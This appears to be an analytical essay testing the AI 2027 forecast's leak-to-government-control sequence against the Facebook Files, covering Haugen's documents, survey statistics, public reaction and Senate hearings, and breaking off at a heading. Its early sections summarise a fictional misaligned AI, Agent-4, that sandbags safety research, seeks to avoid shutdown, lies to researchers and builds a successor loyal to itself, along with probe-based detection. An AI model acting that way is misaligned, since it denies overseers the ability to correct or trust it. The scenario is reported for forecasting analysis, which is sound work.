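# The Facebook Files as a test of whether one leak can force governments to act on AI

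## The leak in the AI 2027 scenario and how a precedent can test it

The Facebook Files are a series of articles that the Wall Street Journal ran in September 2021, based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had taken from the company. The documents included Facebook's own research on harm to teenagers. Haugen also gave them to Congress and to regulators. Her disclosure was a leak because it made internal material public without the company's consent. Five years later, there is a long record of what legislators, regulators and courts did with the documents.

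That record bears on whether governments would act on a leak about AI, and how soon. The people who build an advanced AI system would probably be the first to learn that something was wrong with it, and outsiders might learn of it only if one of them talked. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is unusually specific about how governments would respond. In the story, a newspaper prints a leaked safety memo from an AI company, and within weeks government officials sit on a committee that runs the company.

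Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played rehearsals of a crisis) and on comments from more than 100 people. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They concede that superhuman AI is "an even larger departure from past case studies" than a third world war would be, which is a reason to be cautious about testing the scenario against precedents.

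Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance has read AI 2027, and that the group behind it now proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calls the forecast a work of fiction and correctly notes that one of its creators has pushed the dates back. The leak passage doesn't depend on those dates, because it is a claim about how newspapers, legislators and presidents behave, and we have plenty of history on that.

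### What the memo contains

AI 2027 calls the leading American AI company OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has built Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human thinking speed. The public does not know that Agent-4 exists.

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It seeks to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it.

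The safety team finds only indirect signs of this. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so one explanation is that Agent-4 had been doing these tasks badly on purpose. The team's probes, which detect patterns in a model's internal activity, also keep flagging thoughts of deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Finally, experiments on models that the team deliberately made misaligned show that its training methods would neither remove nor reveal such scheming.

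This evidence does not prove that Agent-4 is misaligned. Probes give false alarms, and the experiments on purpose-built models show only that the company could not detect misalignment if it were there. In an internal memo, the researchers ask the leadership to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor. The leadership hesitates, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

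The AI Futures Project has also published a short summary of the story, in which researchers catch the AI lying about its research before the news leaks. In the full text, they establish those lies only later, after a vote to slow down. The difference matters for any comparison with a real leak, because a company can dismiss a memo full of suspicions more easily than a documented lie. The full text is more detailed, and its weaker evidence makes it harder for the leak to force governments to act.

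### October 2027, link by link

Everything from the leak to the decision falls under the heading of a single month.

1. A whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times, which runs it under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The article also covers the model's skill with bioweapons, its persuasive power and its ability to automate most white-collar jobs.
2. The public turns on the company. OpenBrain was unpopular already, with a net approval of minus 35% in July, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots help the anger along. One American in five now names AI as the country's most important problem.
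3. Congress sends subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority.
4. The White House takes fright. It worries about misalignment, about job losses, and about how much power one private company now holds.
5. The government expands its existing contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit beside the company's leaders. The White House thinks about replacing the chief executive and backs off when employees protest.
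6. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would hand China the lead. The committee votes.

AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 internally. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and eventually all humans die. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 "to slow down and reassess". OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. It shuts the model down only after the researchers catch the copies in contradictory lies.

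Two members changing their minds would turn the vote in one ending into the vote in the other, and the leak comes before both. So even in the scenario, the leak secures only a committee, and the slowdown depends on who sits on it and what they fear. The AI Futures Project credits "immense public pressure" for the vote to slow down, but the public is just as angry in the race ending, where the vote goes the other way.

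It is also unclear how far the leak was responsible for the committee. The White House was already nervous before the memo came out, and the government had a contract with OpenBrain. In February 2027, after China stole an earlier model, the White House placed military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. In August officials drew up plans to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and agreed with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for datacenters. The leak brought in Congress, the public and foreign allies, who had not been informed. A similar committee might plausibly have been formed anyway, a little later.

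When the president finally uses the Defense Production Act, in November of the slowdown ending, he uses it against OpenBrain's American competitors. He effectively closes their advanced AI projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, the company the leak was about.

### How fast is fast

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October training a weaker and safer model, so the leak, the subpoenas, the new committee and the vote must all fit into the first weeks of that month.

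In a later story from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the memo reaches the New York Times on 10 October 2027. The president issues an executive order to have OpenBrain's model and a rival company's model test each other, which takes about a week. By the end of the month, about three weeks after the story breaks, he orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it made the government somewhat more competent in this version.

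The memo does not lead Congress to pass a safety law in either story. In the slowdown ending of the original, Congress approves a few payments to displaced workers. In the 2026 version, it passes a law requiring AI companies to hand over their models for national security tests, but this happens months before the leak. Congress had long been debating that bill, and it passes after a model's careless software update kills four hospital patients. "Swiftly" therefore means within weeks, and it applies to what a president can do alone.

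### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon coined it in 1984 and applied it to crises and disasters, powerful symbols, and even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, still treat Birkland's stricter 1997 definition as the standard one. Under this definition, the event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must harm a definable place or community, or reveal the possibility of future harm to one. Policymakers and the public must learn of it at virtually the same time.

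The OpenBrain leak easily meets the first two conditions but fits the others less well. A misaligned AI threatens everybody, so there is no single damaged area, like a coastline after an oil spill, and no single group of victims to organise. Congress and the public find out at the same time, but the White House has been following the company's progress for months.

A policy window, also Kingdon's idea, is a short period in which attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that problems, proposals and politics develop as separate streams, and an issue gets its chance when the three meet. Signé also summarises a later model by Herweg and colleagues, which splits the window in two. An agenda window joins a problem to a proposal, and a separate decision window determines whether the proposal is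 adopted. Vetoes and party numbers matter a great deal in the decision window. A leak can plausibly open the agenda window, but it does not change the number of votes in the Senate.

The research gives some support to the early links of the OpenBrain chain. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed the dominant issues in their field. Getting from there to a law is harder. DeLeo and colleagues report that policy windows tend to open as experience with a problem accumulates, not after a single event, and that nobody can know beforehand how much force an event will have. In one of their two American examples, the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. In the other, school shootings repeatedly dominate the agenda but seldom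 change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress when the discussion was about AI's economic effects but not when it was about ethics. If that pattern holds, the article's passage on white-collar jobs might do more to produce subpoenas than the misalignment memo. In the scenario, some legislators are angry about jobs and others about misalignment or dangerous capabilities.

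AI 2027 avoids the hard part of the theory, which is getting a law passed. In the scenario, the White House already has a contract with the company and amends it.

### A scale for government responses

"The government acted" can mean almost anything from a senator's angry statement to a seat on the board. Five steps separate the main possibilities.

| Step | What counts | In the scenario's October 2027 |
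|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention | Press coverage, public anger, statements by officials | The New York Times story, the backlash, the complaints of allies |
| 2. Formal inquiry | A public body demands testimony or documents through a hearing, a subpoena or an investigation | Subpoenas from Congress |
| 3. Use of existing powers | A government, regulator or court applies authority it already holds, without a new statute | The amended contract |
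| 4. New statute | A legislature enacts a law aimed at the problem | None |
| 5. Control over the company's decisions | Officials gain a vote, a veto or a power of approval over what the company does next | The Oversight Committee |

Hearings count as step two, however many are held. A fine is step three whatever its size, because the company pays it and then decides for itself what to do next. A bill that passes one chamber and dies in the other does not reach step four. A statute counts from the day it is enacted, but a court may later block it, so the date it takes effect also matters.

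Higher-numbered steps bind the company more tightly, but a government need not take them in order. In the scenario, the government goes from step two to step three to step five within weeks and never takes step four. Judging the effect of a real leak therefore requires knowing the highest step reached, how long each step took, and whether officials took it because of the leak or were already heading there. The cause is usually the hardest to establish, for the same reason that it is hard to say how much the memo contributed to the creation of OpenBrain's committee.

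### What one precedent can tell us

If the Facebook disclosure never got a government to step five, it is false that every big, well-documented leak from a technology company brings officials into the company's management. The AI Futures Project makes a much narrower claim, that a leak about a dangerous AI system does so when the government already has a contract with the company, is frightened by the pace of progress, and believes it is in a race with China. The Facebook case alone would not refute that claim.

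One case is also weak evidence about the odds. Someone who has no idea how often leaks lead to government control might treat every frequency from never to always as equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of (s + 1) / (n + 2) that the next leak will lead to control, after s of n earlier leaks have done so. That probability is 1/2 before any evidence, 1/3 after one failure and 1/6 after four failures. A single failure should therefore lower the person's estimate, but not by much. The rule also assumes that all the cases are of the same kind, which is in dispute when one leak concerns a social network and the other a superhuman AI.

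The precedent is more useful when each step of the scenario is compared separately. The path from newspaper to public anger to congressional inquiry runs through the same institutions in 2021 and in the imagined 2027, so Facebook is a decent test of that path and of how long Congress takes to legislate after an insider gives it documents. Facebook can't test the step in which the White House amends its contract with the AI company to gain a seat in management, because the White House had no such agreement with Facebook.

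Even a fair test may not show why a result occurred. If Congress heard Haugen and then passed nothing, her evidence might have been weaker than it looked, lobbyists might have got in the way, or Congress might simply have followed its habit of rarely passing anything about technology. These explanations have different implications for an AI leak, and one case can't separate them. Looking at other leaks helps a little, as does reading the documents closely. Haugen's documents concerned harm to people already using the product, whereas the OpenBrain memo is a circumstantial argument about something that has not happened yet.

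## What Frances Haugen disclosed and how strong the evidence was

Haugen worked at Facebook for almost two years as a product manager, on a team that dealt with political misinformation. Facebook dissolved the team after the November 2020 US presidential election. The attack on the Capitol in January 2021 made her more worried that the company was doing too little, and she left in May. According to *Frances Haugen*, a case study by AIWI, which advises whistleblowers, she wanted to expose how much Facebook knew about the harm it was causing.

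Before leaving Facebook, Haugen searched its internal message board, where employees could read other teams' research, and photographed what she found on her screen. In November 2021 someone anonymously sent a copy to Harvard. That copy contains roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, according to The Journalist's Resource, a Harvard website for reporters.

Haugen took legal advice before she went public, and the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid helped her get federal whistleblower protection. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors. The complaints accused Facebook of misleading investors, a charge that doesn't require proof that Instagram harms anyone. Congress received redacted copies of the documents.

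The Wall Street Journal opened the Facebook Files on 13 September 2021 with an article on XCheck, a programme that shielded prominent users from the ordinary rules. The most damaging article, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), followed the next day. Facebook published a detailed rebuttal on 26 September. Three days later it released two of the research decks with its own notes on every slide. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* attributes the release to pressure from the backlash. Haugen, anonymous until then, gave her name on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 3 October, two days before she testified to the Senate.

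In late October 2021, almost 20 news outlets began publishing stories based on the Facebook Papers, working from the redacted copies given to Congress (Ortutay, 2021, *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*). Most of the public could not read the documents until *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) began putting them online. Harvard opened a searchable archive in October 2023.

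About four months passed between Haugen's departure and the first article. AI 2027 counts its weeks from publication, so the comparable starting date for the Facebook Files is 13 September.

Facebook's spokespeople attacked her standing as a witness. NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) quotes one of them, Andy Stone, who correctly pointed out during the hearing that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram. But the case rested on documents rather than her memory, and Facebook confirmed that the two most important ones were authentic by releasing them.

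### What the Instagram research consisted of

By 2021 about 22 million American teenagers used Instagram, the photo-sharing app Facebook bought in 2012, every day. The fullest inventory of the leaked research on them is *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper that lists 19 studies in the documents that accompanied the SEC complaints. Several are market research. In one, researchers followed 13 families and found that the eldest child usually decides whether younger siblings join Instagram. Another is a survey of 271 thirteen-year-olds about how they like to communicate.

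Seven of the studies carry most of the evidence on how Instagram made people feel.

| Study | Method and sample | What Facebook asked or measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen Mental Health Deep Dive, October 2019 | Focus groups with 40 teenagers in Los Angeles and London, 8 follow-up calls, and an online survey of about 2,500 teenage users in the US and Britain | Which bad feelings they had had in the past month, and whether any started on Instagram | Most thought Instagram good for them, but those unhappy with their lives were more negative |
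| Hard Life Moments, November 2019 | Survey of 22,410 users aged 13 and over in six countries | Whether they had a given problem, and whether Instagram made it better or worse | Teenage girls with a problem more often answered "better", except on body image |
| Project Daisy, November 2019 to January 2020 | Experiment that hid other people's like counts, with a test on 12% of Instagram's monthly users and three rounds of surveys | Use of the app, revenue, feelings about likes | Users cared less about likes, and revenue fell by about 1% |
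| Teen Girls Body Image and Social Comparison, March 2020 | Focus groups with 15 users aged 13 to 21 who had low body image, diaries from 10 users, interviews with 7 of the diarists | How comparing themselves with others affected them | Participants found comparison worse on Instagram than on other apps |
| Sizing negative social comparison, April 2020 | Survey of 36,000 teenagers in the US, Britain and India | How often other people's posts made them feel worse | 37% of girls often or very often felt worse about their appearance |
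| Social comparison: Topics, celebrities, like counts, selfies, January 2021 | Survey of about 100,000 people in nine countries, 15,000 of them twice, joined to records of what each had seen | Which kinds of post went with feeling worse | Fashion posts, celebrities and high like counts went with more negative comparison |
| Appearance-based social comparison, February 2021 | Survey of 50,590 people in ten countries | How often they compared their looks with others' and saw posts that made them feel worse | 37% of teenage girls often or always saw such posts |

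Almost all the numbers that became famous came from the two slide decks of late 2019, which used smaller and more unusual samples than the 2020 and 2021 surveys.

### Who the percentages describe

The slide "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls" comes from Hard Life Moments, a Facebook survey. Facebook asked each user six yes-or-no questions about the past 30 days, drawn at random from a list of 22 difficulties such as sleep trouble, sadness or dissatisfaction with one's body. None of these questions mentioned Instagram. Users who answered yes to at least one then got a follow-up survey on a single problem, which included a question on whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

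Facebook put the question behind the slide only to some of the girls who had just reported a body-image problem. According to its notes to *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, there were fewer than 150 of them, across six countries. In the company's rebuttal, its head of research said that 22% answered "better" and 45.5% "no impact", which leaves 32.5%, or fewer than 50 girls, who answered "worse". A random sample of 150 girls would have a margin of error between seven and eight points either way, and this sample was not random. Facebook did not correct for the people who ignored the survey or for its uneven distribution of the follow-up questions.

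The 32% figure almost certainly repeats a result from the November 2019 survey. Wells and colleagues took it from a slide in a March 2020 presentation. According to the slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Two of the leaked documents on body image date from that month: a focus-group study with 15, 10 and 7 participants, and a review of earlier literature. Neither included a new survey of teenage girls, so the researchers had probably copied the number from the November survey. Readers who saw both figures in the same article could easily mistake them for independent findings.

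The Journal kept the qualification but did not emphasise it. It described the slide as summarising research about girls "who experience the issues", and the sentence giving the 32% figure included the condition. Others dropped it, including the letter to the SEC, which claimed that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram say the platform makes thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. In Facebook's published breakdown, however, 38% of the girls *who already had such thoughts* answered that Instagram made them better and 49% that it had no impact, which leaves 13% who answered that it made them worse. The 13.5% figure therefore seems to describe only girls who already had such thoughts. Fewer than 200 people of any age or sex answered the follow-up on suicide and self-injury, so even if all of them had been teenage girls, 13.5% would be at most 27 people.

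Wells and colleagues reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. These figures come from the other 2019 deck, the Teen Mental Health Deep Dive. Facebook gave teenagers a list of twelve feelings, including "feeling like you wanted to kill yourself", and asked which they had experienced in the past month. It then asked those who had ticked at least one whether any of those feelings had started on Instagram.

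Facebook later said that the two percentages together represented 16 people. Its researchers had calculated them only among teenagers who said that at least one of the feelings had begun on Instagram. For 16 people to make up 13% of one group and 6% of the other, the two groups together must have had between about 120 and 270 teenagers, though weighting of the answers could shift this range a little. Facebook had surveyed 2,605 teenagers, so the 16 were 0.6% of the full sample, which the company rounded up to 1%.

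The right denominator depends on the question. The 0.6% is more useful to a parent who wants to know the risk for an ordinary teenager, and the 6% and 13% are more useful to a doctor treating suicidal patients. Even 0.6% could be many people. Applied to the 22 million American teenagers who use Instagram daily, it would be about 130,000, though the sample can't support that extrapolation. *Research on Instagram and teens*, from Fairplay, a campaign group that opposes marketing to children, wrongly applied the larger percentages to all teenagers. It listed 13% of British teenagers and 6% of American ones as having had a desire to kill themselves that started on Instagram.

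According to a focus-group slide the Journal also quoted, teenagers blame Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and this reaction was "unprompted". The 40 participants had been selected for problems such as low self-esteem or loneliness. Facebook also disclosed that the moderators' script included a question about how social media could make someone's mental health worse. Some participants may have raised the subject first, but "unprompted" looks doubtful.

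### Facebook's rebuttal

In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Pratiti Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, answered the Journal point by point. She wrote that on 11 of the 12 problems on the disputed slide, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than to say it made it worse. Of those who had felt lonely, for instance, 51% said better and 13% said worse. The figures were 57% and 9% for sadness, and 40% and 12% for anxiety. Boys said better more often than worse on all 12.

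The original deck supports her on this. Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (2021), which reproduces the slides in order, shows that the slide just before the notorious one was titled "Instagram Is More Likely To Make Things Better Than Worse". The Journal mentioned that most teenagers could manage the effects, but far down in the article.

Raychoudhury also stressed that the research measured perceptions and "did not measure causal relationships". That is correct, but it also weakens her claim, a few paragraphs later, that the slide shows Instagram "helps many teens" who are struggling. Girls' opinions cannot show that Instagram relieved their loneliness if they cannot show that it made their body image worse. The follow-up questions on the other problems went to the same kind of self-selected subgroup, so the reassuring percentages are about as unreliable as the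 alarming one.

In the annotated decks, Facebook calls its own researchers' causal wording "myopic" and says one of their subtitles might be "sensationalizing". The company explained that staff presented such slides live to colleagues who understood the shorthand. This is plausible, but OpenBrain's leaders in AI 2027 could similarly say that the safety team's memo was a working document for specialists. Facebook took 12 days to publish its rebuttal, and the Senate hearing it was meant to influence went ahead four days later.

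The rebuttal also concentrated on 2019. Its complaint about denominators doesn't apply to the surveys of 36,000 teenagers in 2020 and 50,590 users in 2021, because Facebook asked everyone those questions, not just people who had reported a problem. In both surveys, 37% of teenage girls said that what they saw on Instagram made them feel worse about their looks often or more than often. In the larger survey, 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their appearance with other people's, and 34% felt a lot of pressure, or extreme pressure, to look perfect. However, 23% of all users often or always saw posts that made them feel better about their bodies. The two surveys provided the leak's strongest evidence of how common the harm to girls' body image was, but they got less attention than the answers of fewer than 150 girls.

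### Whether opinions can show harm

Even with a larger sample, none of these surveys could establish whether Instagram made a girl feel worse, because neither she nor the researchers could observe how she would have felt without it. She may have absorbed the common view that social media is bad for her. If she was already unhappy, she may also have blamed whatever she spent time on. There is some sign of this in Facebook's data, where teenagers dissatisfied with their lives also gave gloomier answers about other parts of their lives. Facebook surveyed no teenagers who stayed off Instagram, so it had no comparison group.

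Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescence, told NPR that most teenagers say yes when asked whether their phones harm them, but that the link mostly disappears when researchers use objective measures. Her peer-reviewed study of 2,100 young people found little evidence of harm to well-being across the population. Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher, ran a nationally representative survey that used a recognised depression scale. She found that 43% of young people said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, while 17% said it usually made them feel worse. She called the comparison with the tobacco industry "a useless distraction".

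Several other researchers also doubted the strength of the evidence. Paul Marsden, the psychologist who runs Digital Wellbeing, described the studies as opinion polls. In Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?*, the psychologist Laurence Steinberg objected that the research lacked a comparison group. Hamilton reports in *Meta's leaked internal research on child and teen mental health* that Andrew Przybylski of Oxford did not consider the research "damning proof" of ill effects.

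In *Facebook has known for a year and a half*, Brown (2021), a psychologist who studies teenagers' use of social media, argued that the leaked findings agreed with earlier outside research. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, counts young people's own accounts, including Meta's surveys, as one of seven lines of evidence. This approach has some merit, since doctors also ask patients what makes their pain worse, and several kinds of weak evidence that agree can add up to a good case. But the leaked surveys are then only one part of that case. After Babel also repeats the one-in-three figure without its condition.

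The leak contained one real experiment, Project Daisy. Facebook and Instagram hid the number of likes on other people's posts from some users, who could still see the likes on their own. Because the company chose who got the new version and compared them with users who did not, it could attribute differences between the groups to the change. Instagram users who got the new version cared less about likes, and negative comparison fell by about 2%. General well-being did not change, as employees told Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, in 2020. Instagram's revenue fell by 1%, give or take 0.9 percentage points.

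The working paper describes Daisy as good for teenagers' well-being, while the Journal reported that it did not improve their lives. Both descriptions have a basis in the documents, because teenagers said that hiding likes had been good for them but their overall well-being scores did not change. Odgers warned about this gap between what teenagers believe about a feature and what happens to them. Daisy changed only one feature, however, so it reveals little about the effect of Instagram as a whole. An experiment in which people stopped using the platform would have come closer to measuring that effect. Facebook had run one, Project Mercury, but it became public only through later court filings.

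### What the company knew and what it said

Those who defended the leak's importance replied that, whether or not Facebook had caused harm, it had evidence of a possible problem and kept it from people who asked. The documents are much stronger evidence for this claim than for causation, because readers can compare the company's private research with its public statements and check the dates.

- In January 2020 Instagram's staff briefed Haidt on their efforts to protect teenagers. He told the Journal that nobody suggested to him that internal research showed a problem. Both of the 2019 decks already existed.
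- In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that the research he had seen pointed to possible mental-health benefits from using social apps to connect with others. Internal documents indicate that a 2020 presentation to him had cited the teenage research. Asked whether the company had studied effects on children, he replied that he believed it had.
- In May 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small".
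- In August 2021 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Zuckerberg in writing for the company's research on young people's mental health. Facebook sent back six pages that included none of its own studies, and explained that it kept internal research confidential to encourage frank discussion.

None of these statements is a plain lie. Zuckerberg spoke of benefits that *can* occur, and "quite small" is a defensible reading of the outside literature. Facebook denied hiding anything and pointed out in its notes on the decks that it had published academic work on social comparison. That work does exist, and some of it is about the Facebook app. But the two senators had asked for the internal studies and did not get them, which is the best-supported charge in the disclosure. Przybylski, who thought the science weak, partly agreed with the charge. He told the Journal that companies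 like Facebook should open their data to independent scientists, because "we can't study the active ingredient" otherwise.

A post in After Babel (2026) for the fifth anniversary of Haugen's testimony links to an archive of 35 known Meta studies on whether its products harm young people, along with 99 exhibits from her disclosure. The post says that Meta "buried" the findings, which is a fair description of the handful of studies that Facebook withheld from the senators in 2021.

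A similar charge would be available against OpenBrain, because the safety team's memo would at least prove that the leadership had received a warning.

### The rest of the documents

The Instagram research was a small part of the material. The Journal's first article revealed that XCheck covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, and that some of them could post things Facebook would have punished anyone else for posting. Facebook had said publicly that its rules applied to everyone.

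Another set of documents dealt with a 2018 change to the formula that ranks posts in the news feed. Facebook gave more weight to comments and reshares, saying it wanted to encourage conversation between friends and family. Its own researchers found that this also rewarded outrage. Haugen regarded the change as the root of the company's problems, because a formula that promotes whatever gets a reaction will favour anger and falsehood. Facebook replied that political division in the United States has older and deeper causes.

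The Facebook Papers added a good deal about countries outside the West. Ortutay reports that Facebook signed up millions of people without hiring moderators, or building software, that could understand their languages. As a result, extremist posts flourished in Afghanistan and Myanmar, while in Arabic the company sometimes removed legitimate speech. Other documents covered the trafficking of domestic workers in the Middle East and false claims about vaccines. Facebook called the selection "curated" and said it could not support fair conclusions about a company with millions of documents. An outsider can't test that objection without seeing the other documents.

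### How the public reacted

The disclosures drew attention immediately. By the end of September, the backlash had led Facebook to pause work on a version of Instagram for children, and senators had called the company's head of safety to testify. The effect on public opinion is less clear, because few pollsters asked the same question before and after the leak.

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the government should regulate major technology companies more than it does now. The share in favour was 51% in 2018, 47% in June 2020 and 56% in April 2021, five months before the leak. It was 44% in April 2022, seven months after the leak, and had returned to 51% by early 2024.

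Support for regulation fell by 12 points over the year that included the Facebook Files. Haugen probably didn't cause the drop, and inflation and the war in Ukraine may have made technology a lower priority for people. Pew also didn't measure support in the autumn of 2021, so it would have missed a surge that faded by spring. But the figures rule out a large and lasting increase.

In a CNN poll of November 2021, about three-quarters of American adults said Facebook was making society worse, and about one in ten said it was making society better. Slightly more than half wanted more federal regulation of the company. CNN had no earlier poll with the same wording, so it is impossible to say how much of this hostility was new, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused personal data had happened only three years before.

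Facebook's net score on CNN's question was below minus 60, much lower than OpenBrain's net approval in AI 2027. The two questions are different, though, and people can use a product they think is bad for society. The comparison suggests that a company can be very unpopular without any rise in demand for regulating its industry.

### The share price and the outage

Facebook's shares closed at about $377 on 13 September 2021 and at about $326 on 4 October, a fall of 13%. Events other than the leak could explain part of this fall. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost between 5% and 6% over the same three weeks. On 22 September Facebook warned that Apple's new privacy rules were interfering with its advertising business, and its shares dropped by about 4% that day. The shares hardly moved on 14 September, when the Instagram article appeared.

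The worst day for Facebook's shares was Monday 4 October, when they fell 4.9%. Haugen had appeared on *60 Minutes* the evening before. Shortly before noon in New York that Monday, an error during routine maintenance cut Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp off from the internet for about six hours. Both events happened between Friday's close and Monday's, so we can't tell from the closing prices how much of the fall each one caused.

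The shares opened about 2% lower, two hours before the outage began, so the outage cannot explain that part of the fall. The Nasdaq lost about 2% over the whole day, and subtracting that leaves a loss of roughly 3% to divide between the interview and the outage. On the Tuesday, with the services back and Haugen testifying to the Senate, the shares rose by about 2%. A few days of trading are limited evidence, but a leak that did serious financial damage should have caused a clearer fall in the share price.

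Investors reacted more strongly to bad business news a few months later than they had to the leak. In February 2022 Meta reported a slight fall in daily users and said it expected Apple's rules to cost it about $10 billion that year. Its shares fell 26% in one day.

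## Why Congress held hearings for five years without passing a law

Congress began hearings on the Facebook Files on 30 September 2021, 17 days after the Wall Street Journal's first article, when Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, testified to a Senate subcommittee on consumer protection. Haugen testified on 5 October and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, on 8 December. Formal inquiry, the second step on the scale of government responses, therefore came as quickly as it does in AI 2027.

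Congress has not taken the fourth step, passing a new statute. At the end of November 2026 it still had no law on how social media companies may design their products for teenagers. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) came closest to becoming one, with 91 senators voting for it in 2024.

### Three hearings in ten weeks

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was its senior Republican. Both had asked Zuckerberg for Facebook's internal research in August 2021, so their investigation had begun before the leak. Davis defended the research much as Facebook's published rebuttal had, and did not commit the company to releasing all of it.

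Haugen was a friendlier witness. Just Security's *A Whistleblower's Testimony* (2021) recounts that Blumenthal and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, likened Facebook to the tobacco companies, which knew from their own research that smoking was harmful and still advertised to the young. Senators of both parties complained that Davis had dissembled and challenged Zuckerberg to appear in person. Blackburn dared Andy Stone, who was on Twitter questioning Haugen's expertise, to testify under oath. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised that Congress would act whether or not Facebook cooperated. Zuckerberg did not testify to the Senate about child safety until January 2024.

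Facebook's corrections made little difference. Just Security reported that a teenage girl had a one-in-three chance of feeling worse about her body from using Instagram. The figure covered only girls who already had body-image problems, as Facebook had pointed out more than a week before the hearing.

Haugen declined to endorse any particular bill. She wanted a regulator that would hear concerns from researchers inside and outside the company, and she wanted outsiders to have access to Facebook's data. She also proposed changing Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. She argued that platforms have limited control over users' posts but complete control over their ranking algorithms, so they should be liable for the algorithms. She opposed breaking up the company.

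At his hearing in December, Mosseri proposed an industry body to set standards for checking ages, designing products for young people and providing parental controls. Companies would have to meet the standards to keep some of their protection under Section 230. Blumenthal replied that the time for self-regulation was over.

The senators agreed about Facebook's conduct but not on a remedy. In Kingdon's terms, the issue had attention and political will, but no single proposal was ready to pass.

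### Bills older than the leak

Several senators at Haugen's hearing recommended bills they had already introduced or co-sponsored. The Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act dealt with personal data, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act with ranking algorithms, and the Kids Internet Design and Safety Act with features and advertising aimed at children. Other senators wanted to amend Section 230. Just Security thought the hearing had improved the chances of a federal privacy law in that Congress. A House committee approved a privacy bill in July 2022, but neither chamber voted on it.

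Children's privacy bills had the longest history. Markey wrote the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, which requires websites to get a parent's permission before they collect data from children under 13. He first tried to update it in 2011 and reintroduced a version every two years. COPPA 2.0, the current version, would extend the protection to teenagers and restrict advertising that targets them. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that supported every attempt, called this "lonely work" in an article that Markey read into the Congressional Record (*Kids Online Safety Act*, 2024).

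The Senate Commerce Committee approved COPPA 2.0 in 2022, the year after the leak. The timing is consistent with Haugen having helped, but the bill then made no further progress for two years.

Blackburn told the Senate in 2024 that it had last passed a successful bill to protect children online in 1998. By that count, Congress had gone 23 years without such a law when Haugen testified in 2021. That record was already good reason to predict five more years without one, whether or not anyone leaked documents.

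### How KOSA reached a vote of 91 to 3

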